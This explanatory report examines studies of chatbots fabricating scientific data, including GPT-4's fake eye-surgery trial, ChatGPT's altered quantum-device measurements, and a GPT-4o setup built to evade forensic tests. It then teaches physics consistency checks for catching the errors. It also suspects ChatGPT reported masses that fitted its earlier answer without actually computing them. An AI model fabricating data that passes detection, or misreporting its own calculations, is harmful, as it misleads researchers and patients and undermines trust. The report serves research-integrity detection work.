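Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua compared data generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with measurements of an unusual short circuit, in which three diodes limit the voltage so that it can run for ten minutes without damage. The paper dates the model to March 2024, which cannot be right, because the earlier GPT-5 came out in 2025.

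The researchers asked for data in two ways. One request gave the supply's voltage and current and named the circuit board and sensor. The other included the full experimental procedure. In both cases, GPT-5.2 wrote a program that generated the numbers. The table shows results for a 2.5-volt supply.

| Property | Measured | Generated, basic request | Generated, full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average voltage | 0.913 V | 2.501 V | 0.054 V |
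| Average current | 8.46 A | 50.0 A | 4.89 A |
| Residual in Ohm's law (RMS) | 5.78 × 10⁻³ Ω | about 10⁻¹⁷ Ω | about 10⁻¹⁷ Ω |
| Autocorrelation of neighbouring voltages | 0.47 | 0.05 | near zero |
| Kurtosis of the current | 0.6 | near zero | 65.4 |

The residual is the gap between the resistance listed in a row and the voltage divided by the current in that row. Ohm's law requires the two to be equal. In the generated data the gap was no larger than a computer's rounding error. Kimuya and colleagues also asked the model to produce the numbers without first writing a program, and found residuals of about 10⁻¹⁵ ohm. They call residuals this small physically impossible for real measurements and conclude that the model had not generated voltage and current as independent readings.

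That conclusion does not follow. According to the paper itself, the program for the basic request added separate random noise to the voltage and the current, then calculated each resistance by dividing the voltage by the current. Resistances calculated this way agree with Ohm's law exactly, however noisy the voltages and currents are. If the voltage is 2.51 and the current is 49.8, the program records the resistance as 0.0504016..., and the residual is zero.

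The real data contain a similar column for power, which equals voltage times current to within about 10⁻¹⁵ watt, presumably because the researchers' software calculated it. The argument applied to resistance would make these real values look invented too.

If the experimenters calculated resistance from the recorded voltage and current, sensor noise cannot explain the measured residual either, but rounding or averaging could. The measured resistance was about 0.108 ohm. Truncating such values to two decimal places would leave a typical residual of 0.0058 ohm if the lost digits were evenly spread. This is almost exactly the reported figure, though the match may be a coincidence.

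A program probably also calculated the numbers that the model supposedly produced directly. A residual of 10⁻¹⁵ ohm requires about fourteen correct digits in every row of a long table, and language models are poor at long division in text.

Excessive agreement with a law is still a useful warning sign when someone claims to have measured all the quantities separately. Suppose a student measures a resistor at 100.0 ohms with one meter, then takes ten pairs of voltage and current readings, each with random errors of 0.2 per cent. Dividing voltage by current combines the two errors:

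√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 per cent

The ten results should therefore scatter by about 0.3 ohm. Ten results of exactly 100.000 would be hard to believe, and so would ten copper cylinders whose separately measured masses and volumes all give a density of 8.96 grams per cubic centimetre. Before rejecting such results, a reader has to know which columns were measured and which were calculated from a formula.

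### Does the experiment support its title?

Some of the generated data were plainly unrealistic. The basic request named a 20-ampere sensor, yet the current averaged 50 amperes. The data from the full procedure had a kurtosis of 65.4, compared with 0 for a bell curve, so rare extreme values accounted for much of the spread. The program had switched abruptly between one set of rules for when the diodes limited the voltage and another for when they did not.

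Other comparisons are weaker. The basic request did not mention the diodes, so the model had no information from which to predict the voltage of 0.913 volts. Drift makes readings taken close together more strongly correlated than readings taken further apart. The request specified one value every two seconds, but the experiment took readings more often, which may explain part of the gap in autocorrelation. The paper also reports peaks near 30 hertz in the generated data, but values recorded every two seconds cannot show frequencies above 0.25 hertz.

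In the data from the full procedure, the current tended to fall as the voltage rose. Kimuya and colleagues consider this nonsensical, and for a fixed resistor it would be wrong. But if the resistance of the short circuit varies, a higher resistance reduces the current and raises the voltage across the short circuit. With a 2.5-volt source that has an internal resistance of 0.5 ohm, raising the short circuit's resistance from 0.005 to 0.015 ohm lowers the current from 4.95 to 4.85 amperes and raises the voltage from 0.025 to 0.073 volts.

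The equation used as the physical benchmark fits the real measurements badly. Its R² was −0.063 at one supply voltage and −0.027 at the other, so it predicted the voltage slightly worse than the average would have. The fitted resistance was 0.001 ohm, the lowest value the fitting program allowed. When the same thing happened with generated data, the paper treated it as a sign of pathology.

The overall "Generative Fidelity Score" has similar problems. The score for data from the full procedure is zero in the abstract but undefined in the results section. Half of the score depends on a formula that awards more points for smaller residuals in Ohm's law, so it would favour the perfection that the paper condemns.

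The title presents the paper as an explanation of why language models in general fail to generate scientific data beyond their training distribution (the range of cases their training covered). Under the theory, a task lies beyond this "novelty horizon" if it needs a combination of conditions outside that range, a causal relationship the model did not learn from text, or information from after the model's training. A fair test would compare familiar and unfamiliar experiments, using several models and many repeats. This study used only one model and one circuit at two supply voltages, and it describes no repeats. Outsiders also cannot establish what lies beyond GPT-5.2's training data, because OpenAI has not published it.

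The theory also predicts reasonable data at low voltages, where the ordinary form of Ohm's law applies. All the data from the full procedure fell in that range, yet they failed by the paper's own standards. The authors take this to mean that the model's grasp of even simple relationships is superficial. But if success and failure at low voltage can both support the theory, the result does little to test it.

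The evidence supports a narrower finding, that GPT-5.2 wrote simulations with generic noise and too little detail about the instrument. There is better reason to doubt that a chatbot can predict the result of a truly new experiment. Lehr (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success in predicting highly novel data. Predicting a result is different from making data look realistic, since a data file can have convincing noise and still give the wrong result.

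### Convincing data from quantum devices

Frolov and Kravchenko (2026), at the University of Pittsburgh, obtained much more realistic data in *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*. They used a data-analysis app inside ChatGPT, mostly with GPT-5.4, to synthesize data for experiments on tiny electronic devices that physicists study for quantum computers.

One set of four graphs imitates measurements of a transmon, a superconducting circuit that can store a quantum bit. The graphs match each other closely enough to have come from a single device, and they include noise and the sudden jumps that stray electric charges cause in real measurements. A paper on a new transmon normally contains graphs of this kind.

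In another test, the researchers had ChatGPT alter real data. The original measurements, from a very thin wire coated with a superconductor, showed a signal with an ordinary explanation. The altered version suggested a Majorana zero mode, a long-sought state that might make quantum computers more reliable. The most important change affected only a narrow strip of the image, and the rest of the noise and detail came from the original measurements. ChatGPT also produced noise with the same mix of frequencies as recordings from a common laboratory amplifier.

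These results suggest that a model can imitate measurements without having seen similar ones. Frolov and Kravchenko point out that basic equations describe many of the clearest signals in this field, and that physicists often publish the data that fit simple models best. A chatbot that can turn the equations into a program does not need old measurements. Kimuya and colleagues chose a circuit that appears in few textbooks and did not let the model improve its first attempt, whereas the Pittsburgh researchers refined theirs.

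The two studies agree more closely about instruments. When ChatGPT had no recording to imitate, it used its own noise model, which did not match any common laboratory instrument. It could also leave out physical details of real devices, such as a transmon's higher energy levels, an omission a specialist might notice.

No outside experts judged the data in a blind test, so it is not known how many referees would mistake the graphs for real ones. But Frolov works on such devices, so his judgement that the graphs resemble published figures carries some weight.

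ChatGPT did much worse with long series of measurements. It lost track of earlier changes to a dataset and could not reliably return to a previous version. A real project also produces far more data than the model can take in at once. Frolov and Kravchenko describe these failures from experience and do not report how often they occurred or after how many steps.

### A fake trial of eye surgery

Medical researchers had warned about invented data three years earlier. Hanson's *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* describes a letter that Andrea Taloni and two colleagues published in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in November 2023 about a clinical trial that never took place. They had asked GPT-4 for data on two operations for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. They wanted the data to show that replacing only the outer layers of the cornea gave better results than replacing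 its full thickness, a conclusion that the evidence did not support. GPT-4 supplied a dataset that an untrained reader would have found plausible.

The journal *Nature* had two specialists, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, screen the dataset. They found patients whose names did not match their sex and no link between patients' vision before and after surgery. Wilkinson told Hanson that every GPT dataset he had examined was "pretty poor".

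*Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, a post on the blog Science Surf, examines the same file, which Taloni's group shared with the blog, and adds several faults to the list. No values were missing, which hardly ever happens with real patients. Some operations took place at weekends, although this kind of surgery is not urgent. Suspiciously many patients were 17 years old, one measure of vision took only five different values, and some digits occurred too often. Finding most of these faults takes only a calendar or a simple count.

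The specialists did not agree on everything. *Nature*'s screeners treated the lack of a link between vision before and after surgery as a warning sign, while the blogger did not expect a strong link. Judging whether a pattern is suspicious may therefore depend on knowledge of the disease, and comparing the data with data from real patients would settle the question better than intuition.

Wilkinson thought that most people who fake data lack the knowledge to instruct a chatbot well. Taloni replied, in effect, that a determined person would try more than once and could have the faults in the data corrected one by one.

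A later study, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni, 2025), supports Taloni's concern. In November 2024, researchers had GPT-4o produce two rounds of twelve datasets each. In the first round, 103 of 304 forensic tests found signs of fabrication. For the second, the researchers set up a version of the model to avoid such signs. Only 14 of 304 tests then found any, and four of the twelve datasets passed as authentic.

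Even genuine data fail some tests by chance. If each test wrongly flagged one genuine dataset in twenty, 304 tests would produce about 15 false alarms. The second round's results were therefore close to what genuine data might produce, but the remaining faults were concentrated in certain datasets, where an examiner could still find them.

### The case for publishing full raw data

Statistical screening works best against fakes of a known kind. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* tested it on genetic measurements from 100 real tumour samples and 50 invented ones. Programs trained on such data told the two apart with nearly perfect accuracy from how often each digit occurred. But the researchers chose the three methods used to make the fakes, and none involved a chatbot.

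*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is possible for the stated number of people. If 25 patients give their ages in whole years, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so 47.32 is possible but 47.33 is not. The test can catch an average that someone made up, but not one that a program correctly calculated from invented patients. Similarly, Ohm's law cannot expose a resistance calculated from an invented voltage and current.

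Frolov and Kravchenko doubt that statistical detection will be enough. Someone who fakes data with a chatbot can take the known tests into account, and better detectors are likely to lead to better fakes. Small changes to real data are even harder to detect, because nearly all the digits and noise are genuine. They also have little faith in watermarks, hidden marks that an AI company could add to generated data, because people could scramble the data afterwards or switch to another company's model. A tamper-proof digital record can show that nobody changed a file after it was registered, but not that the file was genuine to begin with.

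One recommendation is that researchers publish their full raw data. A typical paper on quantum devices shows five to ten datasets out of hundreds or thousands. The complete record may fill thousands of files with times, temperatures, magnetic fields and instrument settings, and anyone inventing the record would have to keep them consistent. Eight files on one device form 28 pairs that could contradict each other, while 1,000 files form 499,500.

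Each device also has its own pattern of peaks, dips and jumps, which should recur whenever the experimenters return to the same conditions. Someone who altered every file as the instrument recorded it would have to maintain the false signal in all later measurements, and Frolov and Kravchenko expect contradictions to accumulate.

Before ChatGPT existed, editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patient data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44 per cent of them, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. The trials were not a random sample of medical research, so the figure is weak evidence of how common fraud is elsewhere. But Wilkinson told Hanson that most journals do not carry out such checks. He also warned that reviews combining many trials assess the trials' methods but not their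 authenticity, so a fake trial with a well-written protocol can influence treatment.

Raw data help only if somebody examines them, and hospitals cannot always publish patients' records. Raw data may also become a weaker safeguard as long records that would be hard to invent now become easier to invent. Frolov and Kravchenko saw ChatGPT improve considerably between their first tests in 2023 and their last in 2026, and they expect further progress. They regard independent replication as the strongest test of a discovery, but it is also the most expensive, and a laboratory that tries to reproduce invented data may spend months on an effect that never existed.

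## Testing a chatbot's numbers with physical laws

A consistency check tests whether a set of numbers obeys a law or definition that links them. It can expose some wrong numbers in a minute, while repeating an experiment can take months. It needs no reference values, so it works even for numbers that describe an imaginary planet.

*Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicists examine an equation. They compare its units, estimate the size of the result, follow its trends and try special and extreme cases. The same methods work on a chatbot's numbers. In a survey of 31 physicists at one university, respondents considered such methods indispensable and thought students find extreme cases harder than units. It therefore makes sense to check the units first and move on to the harder checks if the numbers pass.

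### Units, size and hard limits

Both sides of an equation must have the same unit. The buoyant force on a submerged object, for example, is the density of the liquid times the strength of gravity times the submerged volume. The units, kg/m³ × m/s² × m³, multiply to kg·m/s², or newtons. If a chatbot left out the volume, the result would not have units of force.

Most evidence on how many errors a unit check catches comes from students' work. *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013) found that a unit check could have alerted 10 per cent of 42 students to a mistake in one part of an exam problem, and 33 per cent of 40 students in another part. *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019) concluded that checking units would probably be the most effective check for students, who rarely do it unprompted. A unit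 check probably catches fewer errors in values that a chatbot recalls, because a model learns a quantity's usual unit and format.

A unit can also be of the right kind and still be wrong. The NASA Exoplanet Archive, a public database of planets around other stars, lists such errors in published papers. In 2024, Mahajan and colleagues gave the mass of the planet GJ 1214 b as 8.41 Jupiter masses instead of 8.41 Earth masses. A unit check would miss this error because both are units of mass.

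The planet's density does show the error. GJ 1214 b has about 2.7 times the Earth's radius, and the Earth's average density is 5.51 g/cm³. With a mass of 8.41 Earths, the planet's density is

5.51 × 8.41 / 2.7³ ≈ 2.4 g/cm³

which lies between the densities of water and rock. Jupiter has 318 times the Earth's mass, so the misprint would give about 750 g/cm³. Osmium, the densest element on Earth, has a density of 22.6.

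Everyday experience can also supply a rough estimate. Hofmann and colleagues divide the Sun's power of 4 × 10²⁶ watts by the area of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit and get about 1,400 watts per square metre, roughly the power of a toaster. If the correct figure were 14,000, as a chatbot might claim, a two-square-metre solar panel that converts 20 per cent of the light would produce 5,600 watts, but real panels of that size produce about 400. This kind of estimate reveals a misplaced decimal point but is too rough to distinguish 1,400 from 1,300.

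Physical laws make some values impossible, whatever the details of the problem. *DO VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist of them for an AI program that grades engineering solutions. Mass, density and absolute temperature must be positive, and heat cannot flow from cold to hot by itself. No heat engine can exceed the Carnot efficiency, which is 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot with both temperatures in kelvin. An engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin can therefore turn at most 40 per cent of its heat into work. An answer of 45 per cent would break this limit, even though it looks reasonable.

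Another error in the NASA list breaks a simpler law, that a planet cannot block more light than its star gives off. When the planet TOI-7166 b passes in front of its star, the star dims by 6,776 parts per million, or 0.68 per cent. Barkaoui and colleagues (2025) printed the figure as parts per thousand, which would mean that the planet blocks almost seven times the star's light.

Physical laws can also limit how fast a quantity changes. Kimuya and colleagues, who compared GPT-5.2's invented circuit data with real measurements, point out that the current through a coil cannot rise faster than the voltage divided by the coil's inductance. With 5 volts across a coil of 0.1 henry, the current can rise by at most half an ampere in a hundredth of a second. A table that shows it rising by 3 amperes in that time is wrong, even if 3 amperes is an ordinary current.

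### Limiting cases, trends and conservation laws

*Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) describes how to check a formula with an extreme case. The solver imagines a quantity becoming very large, very small or equal to some special value, decides from intuition what should happen, and compares that with the formula's result.

Hofmann and colleagues use the example of a 5-kilogram street lamp that hangs from two cables midway between two walls. Each cable pulls with a force of *mg*/(2 cos *α*), where *α* is its angle from the vertical. At 75 degrees the force is 95 newtons, about twice the lamp's weight. Few people could say whether that is right, but it is easy to see that two vertical cables must each carry half the lamp's weight, which is 49 newtons in total. If a chatbot's table gives 49 newtons per cable at zero degrees, the chatbot has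 probably left out the 2, and the other forces in the table are probably also double what they should be.

In special cases, physical laws can also require two entries in a table to match. Without air resistance, balls thrown at the same speed at 30 and 60 degrees travel the same horizontal distance if they land at the height from which they were thrown. If a table gives different distances for the two angles, at least one of them is wrong.

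A formula can pass these tests and still be wrong. A simple pendulum's period is 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *l* is its length. Hofmann and colleagues note that any other number in place of 2π would pass the same checks, because the unit would still be seconds and a longer pendulum would still swing more slowly. Without the 2π, a pendulum one metre long would have a period of 0.32 seconds instead of 2.0. Estimating the size of the answer catches this error, since a weight on a metre of string plainly does not swing back and forth three times a second.

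A trend check tests the order and spacing of the values in a table. For example, the pressure at which water boils is 101.4, 143.4, 198.7, 270.3 and 361.5 kilopascals at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 °C. Suppose a chatbot swaps two digits and gives 189.7 for the third value. The pressures still rise, and so do the steps between them (42, 46, 81 and 91), but the steps should grow smoothly. They grow by 13, 16 and 20 in the correct table, and by 4, 34 and 11 in the faulty one. The check works only where the quantity changes smoothly, so a real melting or boiling point within the table can look like an error.

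Conservation laws require certain totals, such as mass, to be the same before and after a reaction. When 16 grams of methane burn with 64 grams of oxygen, they produce 44 grams of carbon dioxide and 36 grams of water, so the total stays at 80 grams. If a chatbot gives 18 grams of water, the total is 18 grams short, probably because it overlooked that each molecule of methane yields two of water. An incorrect answer of 40 grams of each product would pass this test, because the total is still 80 grams. Checking each element separately would catch the error, because the methane contains 12 grams of carbon and 40 grams of carbon dioxide contain only 10.9.

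### How many numbers a law can test

Some physical laws link several values, so they can expose errors even when each value looks reasonable by itself. But a law can test a set of numbers only if the set contains more numbers than can vary independently under that law.

Density equals mass divided by volume. If a chatbot gives only the mass and volume of a metal block, no consistency check is possible, because any mass and any volume correspond to some density. If it also gives the density, one test is possible, because someone could choose any two of the values freely, but those two would determine the third. In general, the number of independent tests is the number of values minus the number that one could choose freely.

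A single test cannot show which value is wrong, but two tests often can. For example, a resistor might have a voltage of 12 volts, a current of 2 amperes, a resistance of 6 ohms and a power of 24 watts. Any two of these values determine the other two, so there are two independent tests. Kimuya and colleagues list four relations, each linking three of the four quantities. The table shows what happens when one value is wrong.

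| Wrong value | *R* = *V*/*I* | *P* = *VI* | *P* = *I*²*R* | *P* = *V*²/*R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage of 13 V | fails | fails | holds | fails |
| Current of 3 A | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Resistance of 7 Ω | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Power of 26 W | holds | fails | fails | fails |

Only the relation that doesn't include the wrong value still holds. If the first two relations hold, the other two must hold as well, so the four are not independent tests. The method also assumes that only one value is wrong.

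A relation also tests nothing if a program used it to calculate one of the values, as GPT-5.2's program did for resistance.

### How much disagreement rounding allows

Numbers in a table rarely satisfy a physical law exactly, because they have been rounded. A reader checking them therefore needs a tolerance, which is the largest discrepancy that rounding could cause.

A printed value of 1.20 may be off by 0.005, or about 0.4 per cent. When a law multiplies or divides values, their percentage errors add up. Powers count several times. If *R* is 1 per cent too high, *R*³ is about 3 per cent too high, because 1.01³ is 1.0303. If *T* is 1 per cent too low, dividing by *T*² makes the result about 2 per cent too high. In symbols, the error in *R*³/*T*² satisfies, to a good approximation,

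relative error of *R*³/*T*² ≤ 3 × (relative error of *R*) + 2 × (relative error of *T*)

The two sides are equal only when both errors have their largest size and push the result the same way. Usually the errors are smaller or partly cancel, so a residual just inside the tolerance is worth checking if it occurs in row after row. A residual several times the tolerance cannot come from rounding.

For measured data, the tolerance has to include the errors of the instruments. Kimuya and colleagues expect the residuals of real measurements to scatter evenly around zero, with a spread that matches those errors. If the residuals all lie on one side of zero, or grow steadily from row to row, random error alone doesn't explain them. Residuals much smaller than the instruments' errors are also suspicious, because real measurements would scatter more. An example is a table of ten cylinders that all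 have exactly the density of copper.

### Five planets around a B1 star

Pinochet (2025), in *Networked Observatory for Virtual Astronomy (NOVA)*, describes a lesson in which ChatGPT acts as an observatory and simulates planets for secondary-school students. The students know that the data are simulated, and must use them to confirm Kepler's third law and then apply the law to calculate the star's mass. Pinochet prints a real exchange with ChatGPT but does not name the model. In the exchange, ChatGPT was asked for "realistic data" on five evenly spaced planets in circular orbits around a B1 star, a hot, blue, massive type of star.

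Kepler's third law follows from Newton's law of gravitation. For a planet of mass *m* that circles a star of mass *M* at distance *R* and speed *v*, gravity supplies exactly the force that keeps the planet on its circle:

*GMm*/*R*² = *mv*²/*R*

The planet covers the circumference 2π*R* in one period *T*, so *v* = 2π*R*/*T*. Substituting this and rearranging gives

*R*³/*T*² = *GM*/(4π²)

The right-hand side depends only on the star, so *R*³/*T*² must be the same for every planet that orbits it. The Earth is 1 astronomical unit (AU) from the Sun and takes 1 year to go round it, so in these units the ratio is 1 for the Sun. For any other star, it equals the star's mass in solar masses.

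ChatGPT's table contains five radii and five periods. Given the radii and one period, the law fixes the other four periods, so the table allows four independent tests. The ratios below, which Pinochet did not publish, were calculated for this report from the printed radii and periods. The last column shows how far rounding could shift each ratio.

| Planet | *R* (AU) | *T* (years) | *R*³ | *T*² | *R*³/*T*² | Range that rounding allows |
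|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.728 | 0.0900 | 19.2 | 18.3–20.1 |
| B | 2.40 | 0.85 | 13.824 | 0.7225 | 19.1 | 18.8–19.5 |
| C | 3.60 | 1.49 | 46.656 | 2.2201 | 21.0 | 20.8–21.2 |
| D | 4.80 | 2.23 | 110.592 | 4.9729 | 22.2 | 22.1–22.4 |
| E | 6.00 | 3.07 | 216.000 | 9.4249 | 22.9 | 22.8–23.1 |

The ratios for planets A and B agree, but the ranges for C, D and E do not overlap with theirs or with one another. The ratio rises by about 20 per cent from B to E, while rounding could account for less than 2 per cent at B and 0.6 per cent at E. The true tolerances may be even smaller, because the evenly spaced radii are probably exact.

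A reader can find the same fault with almost no arithmetic. Planet D is four times as far from the star as planet A, so by Kepler's law its period must be 4^1.5 = 8 times as long. Planet A's period is 0.30 years, which makes planet D's 2.40 years, but the table gives 2.23. If planets A and B are right, the periods of C, D and E should be 1.56, 2.40 and 3.35 years.

A wrong value for the gravitational constant or the length of a year could not cause the drift either, because it would change all five masses by the same percentage. This form of the law ignores the planets' own masses, but even Jupiter, with about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, raises the ratio by only 0.1 per cent. To raise it from 19.2 to 22.9, planet E would need to be 3.7 times as heavy as the Sun, which would make it a star.

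In some real systems the ratio increases with distance. Stars far from the centre of a galaxy orbit more mass than stars near it, because there is matter between the inner and outer orbits. A drift in measured data can therefore be a discovery, but the request for this simulation specified one star and five planets, so a drift in its data could not reveal anything new about the system.

### Locating the error in the star's mass

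In the lesson, students first plot *R*³ against *T*² and read the star's mass from the slope of the best-fit line. They then calculate the mass from each planet separately, ask ChatGPT to do the same, and compare the results. From the graph, ChatGPT reported a slope of 3.47 and therefore a mass of 3.47 solar masses. It gave 3.50 solar masses from planet A and 3.44 from planet D.

These three results agree to within 2 per cent, but none can be right. Planet A is farther from its star than the Earth is from the Sun, yet its year lasts only 0.30 of an Earth year. To orbit that quickly, even a planet at the Earth's distance would need a star of 1/0.30², or about 11, solar masses, and a planet farther out would need a more massive one.

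ChatGPT wrote out its calculation for planet A in SI units (metres, kilograms and seconds), which makes it possible to check each step. It started from the correct formula,

*M* = 4π²*R*³/(*GT*²)

and converted the radius and period with the correct factors:

*R* = 1.20 × 1.496 × 10¹¹ m = 1.795 × 10¹¹ m, so *R*³ = 5.785 × 10³³ m³

*T* = 0.30 × 3.154 × 10⁷ s = 9.462 × 10⁶ s, so *T*² = 8.953 × 10¹³ s²

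With *G* = 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ N·m²/kg² and 4π² = 39.48, the mass is

*M* = (39.48 × 5.785 × 10³³) / (6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ × 8.953 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.82 × 10³¹ kg

Dividing by the Sun's mass of 1.989 × 10³⁰ kilograms gives 19.2 solar masses, the same as the short calculation in astronomical units. ChatGPT put the same numbers into the same formula but wrote 6.96 × 10³⁰ kilograms. It then correctly divided this by the Sun's mass to get 3.50. It therefore made the arithmetic error when calculating the formula's value.

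For planet D, the correct mass is 4.43 × 10³¹ kilograms, or 22.3 solar masses, but ChatGPT gave 6.84 × 10³⁰ kilograms. The correct mass is 5.5 times ChatGPT's figure for planet A and 6.5 times its figure for planet D. A wrong constant or unit would have changed both figures by the same factor, so it can't explain the two errors.

The slope of 3.47 is also wrong. Between planets A and E, *T*² rises by 9.33 and *R*³ rises by 214, but a line with that slope would rise by only 32. A spreadsheet's best-fit line has a slope of about 23.1.

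It is unclear why the three wrong masses agree so well. The two later results, 3.50 and 3.44, average exactly 3.47, the value ChatGPT had already given in the same chat. ChatGPT may have produced masses that fitted its earlier answer instead of evaluating the formula, but a single exchange is not enough to tell.

Arithmetic errors were also common in a larger test, in which Wasiq and colleagues had an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solve engineering problems. They used another model to classify its errors, then inspected them by hand. Arithmetic was among the most frequent categories in all three subjects examined, with 49 errors in fluid mechanics, 45 in heat and mass transfer and 80 in mechanics of materials. Both that model and the one behind NOVA are old by late-2026 standards. A current chatbot that ran a short program for the calculation would almost certainly get 19.2 from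 planet A, but the table would still be faulty.

### The mass of a real B1 star

Even if the arithmetic is correct, the mass calculated from the table may not be that of a B1 star. Pinochet describes the star as being on the main sequence, the long stage in which a star turns hydrogen into helium. *A Modern Mean Dwarf Stellar Color and Effective Temperature Sequence* (Mamajek, 2022) lists typical properties of such stars, including a mass of 11.8 solar masses for type B1.

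| How the mass was obtained | Solar masses |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from the graph | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT, from planet A | 3.50 |
| ChatGPT, from planet D | 3.44 |
| Recalculated from the five planets | 19.1 to 22.9 |
| Recalculated from the slope of the graph | 23.1 |
| Typical B1 main-sequence star | 11.8 |

The masses that ChatGPT reported are less than a third of the typical value, and the masses calculated from its table are 1.6 to 1.9 times the typical value. In Mamajek's list, 3.47 solar masses corresponds to a much cooler star of type B8, while 19 to 23 solar masses corresponds to hotter stars of types O9.5 to O8.

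Mamajek calls the masses in the list tentative, and stars of the same type vary in mass, but the variation is too small to matter here. Three B1 stars have masses of 10.6, 11.3 and 14.5 times the Sun's, which astronomers measured from the stars' orbits around companion stars.

The periods therefore have two separate faults. They are inconsistent with each other under Kepler's law, and they are too short for the kind of star requested. For a star of 11.8 solar masses, the five planets would have periods of 0.38, 1.08, 1.99, 3.06 and 4.28 years. The consistency check revealed the first fault without outside information, but finding the second required a reference value.

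### A straight line that hides the drift

The graph in the lesson is a much weaker test than the five separate masses. A best-fit line through the five points has an *R*² of 0.9996, so the points look as if they lie on a straight line. Because *R*³ runs from 2 to 216, Planet E dominates the fit, and the inner planets sit in a corner of the graph where a miss of two or three units is too small to see.

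The intercept and slope of the best-fit line are warning signs. Kepler's law requires a line through the origin, but this one crosses the vertical axis at about −2.7 and therefore predicts a negative *R*³ for planet A, which is impossible. Its slope of 23.1 is also higher than the mass calculated from any individual planet. Forcing the line through the origin lowers the slope to 22.7 but still gives one mass, although the table implies several.

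The worksheet asks students whether the results for the five planets agree, and a careful group would find that they don't. But Pinochet deliberately left out the calculation of uncertainties to keep the lesson simple, so students have no margin of error for telling a real disagreement from rounding. They also use rounded constants, such as 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres for the astronomical unit, which raise all five masses by about 0.9 per cent. The rounding causes a small, harmless difference between the results from the graph and the formula.

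In the next step of the worksheet, students go back to the chatbot to check their answers. A group that had correctly calculated 19.2 solar masses from planet A would see 3.50 and would then be asked where they could have made errors. If the plot is not a straight line, the teacher guide, which Pinochet adapted from a draft by ChatGPT, gives calculation errors or incorrect units as the cause and advises teachers to check the students' work. If the graph and the formula disagree, it gives unit conversion or excessive rounding as the cause. It does not mention that the simulated periods might break the law.

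Asking the chatbot whether its numbers obey physics may not help, since models can also raise false alarms. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), an Opus model without numerical tools flagged some material formulas as breaking physical constraints, but 97 per cent of those formulas obeyed them. Calculating *R*³/*T*² in a spreadsheet column is more reliable and takes about as long as typing the question.

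### The same test on solar cells

Researchers who collect data on a large scale use consistency checks routinely. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, extract measurements of solar cells from published papers. Four of the values are linked. Under standard light, a cell's efficiency in per cent is

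efficiency = *J* × *V* × *FF* / 100

where *J* is the current per area in milliamperes per square centimetre, *V* is the voltage in volts, and *FF* is the fill factor in per cent, which measures how close the cell comes to delivering its full current and full voltage at once. The program discards a cell if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

That tolerance is about as large as the discrepancy rounding can cause. Suppose a paper reports 24.1 milliamperes, 1.12 volts and a fill factor of 79.0 per cent, which give an efficiency of 21.3 per cent. Rounding could make the current wrong by 0.2 per cent of its value, the voltage by 0.4 per cent and the fill factor by 0.1 per cent. Together, these errors could change the calculated efficiency by about 0.7 per cent of its value, or 0.15 percentage points. Rounding the reported efficiency to one decimal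 place could add up to 0.05, for a total of about 0.2 percentage points.

Of the 4,279 cells that the program extracted, 99.6 per cent pass the check. In an older database that people filled in by hand, only 82.2 per cent of 40,640 cells pass. But the program applies the check as it collects the data and removes entries that fail, so the comparison does not show that the model reads papers more accurately than people do. Most of the few remaining failures occur where the program got the brightness of the light wrong.

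Some of the failures in the older database come from typing errors, and some from combining values that belong to different cells or different measurements. Others may come from correct averages. Suppose one cell has a current of 20, a voltage of 1.0 and a fill factor of 60, and another has 24, 1.1 and 80. Their efficiencies are 12.0 and 21.1 per cent, which average 16.6. But applying the formula to the average current, voltage and fill factor gives 16.2, so the averages fail the test by 0.4 percentage points even though every measurement is right.

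Planet databases can contain similar contradictions. According to the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *About the Planetary Systems Composite Planet Data Table*, the values in one row may come from different papers and are "not necessarily self-consistent". A chatbot that copied a row accurately could therefore give a density that doesn't match the mass and radius. The archive also calculates some missing masses, radii and densities from the other values. If it calculated the density from the mass and radius, the three values will agree even if one of the measurements is wrong.

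Shabih and colleagues also exclude cells with a voltage of 1.56 volts or more, or an efficiency of 27.5 per cent or more. These are practical limits for cells with a single light-absorbing layer, not laws of nature, and cells with two layers can exceed them. A chatbot's efficiency figure of 30 per cent may therefore be wrong for a single-layer cell but right for a two-layer one.

### Consistent tables that are still wrong

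A table can pass all these tests and still be wrong in every row, because the tests don't detect errors that are consistent with the laws. With five planets, Kepler's law provides four tests for ten numbers, which leaves six numbers free to vary.

The simplest example is multiplying all the periods by the same number. This changes the ratio *R*³/*T*², but the ratio is still the same for every planet, so the table now describes a heavier or lighter star. Anyone who knows the star's mass can detect the change.

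Another change, multiplying every radius by some number *a* and every period by *a*^1.5, leaves even the mass intact. *R*³ grows by a factor of *a*³, and *T*² grows by (*a*^1.5)², which is also *a*³, so their ratio stays the same. The table shows the result for four solar system planets with *a* = 1.21, for which *a*^1.5 is 1.331.

| Planet | Real *R* (AU) | Real *T* (years) | Altered *R* | Altered *T* | Altered *R*³/*T*² |
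|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.875 | 0.819 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.210 | 1.331 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.844 | 2.504 | 1.000 |
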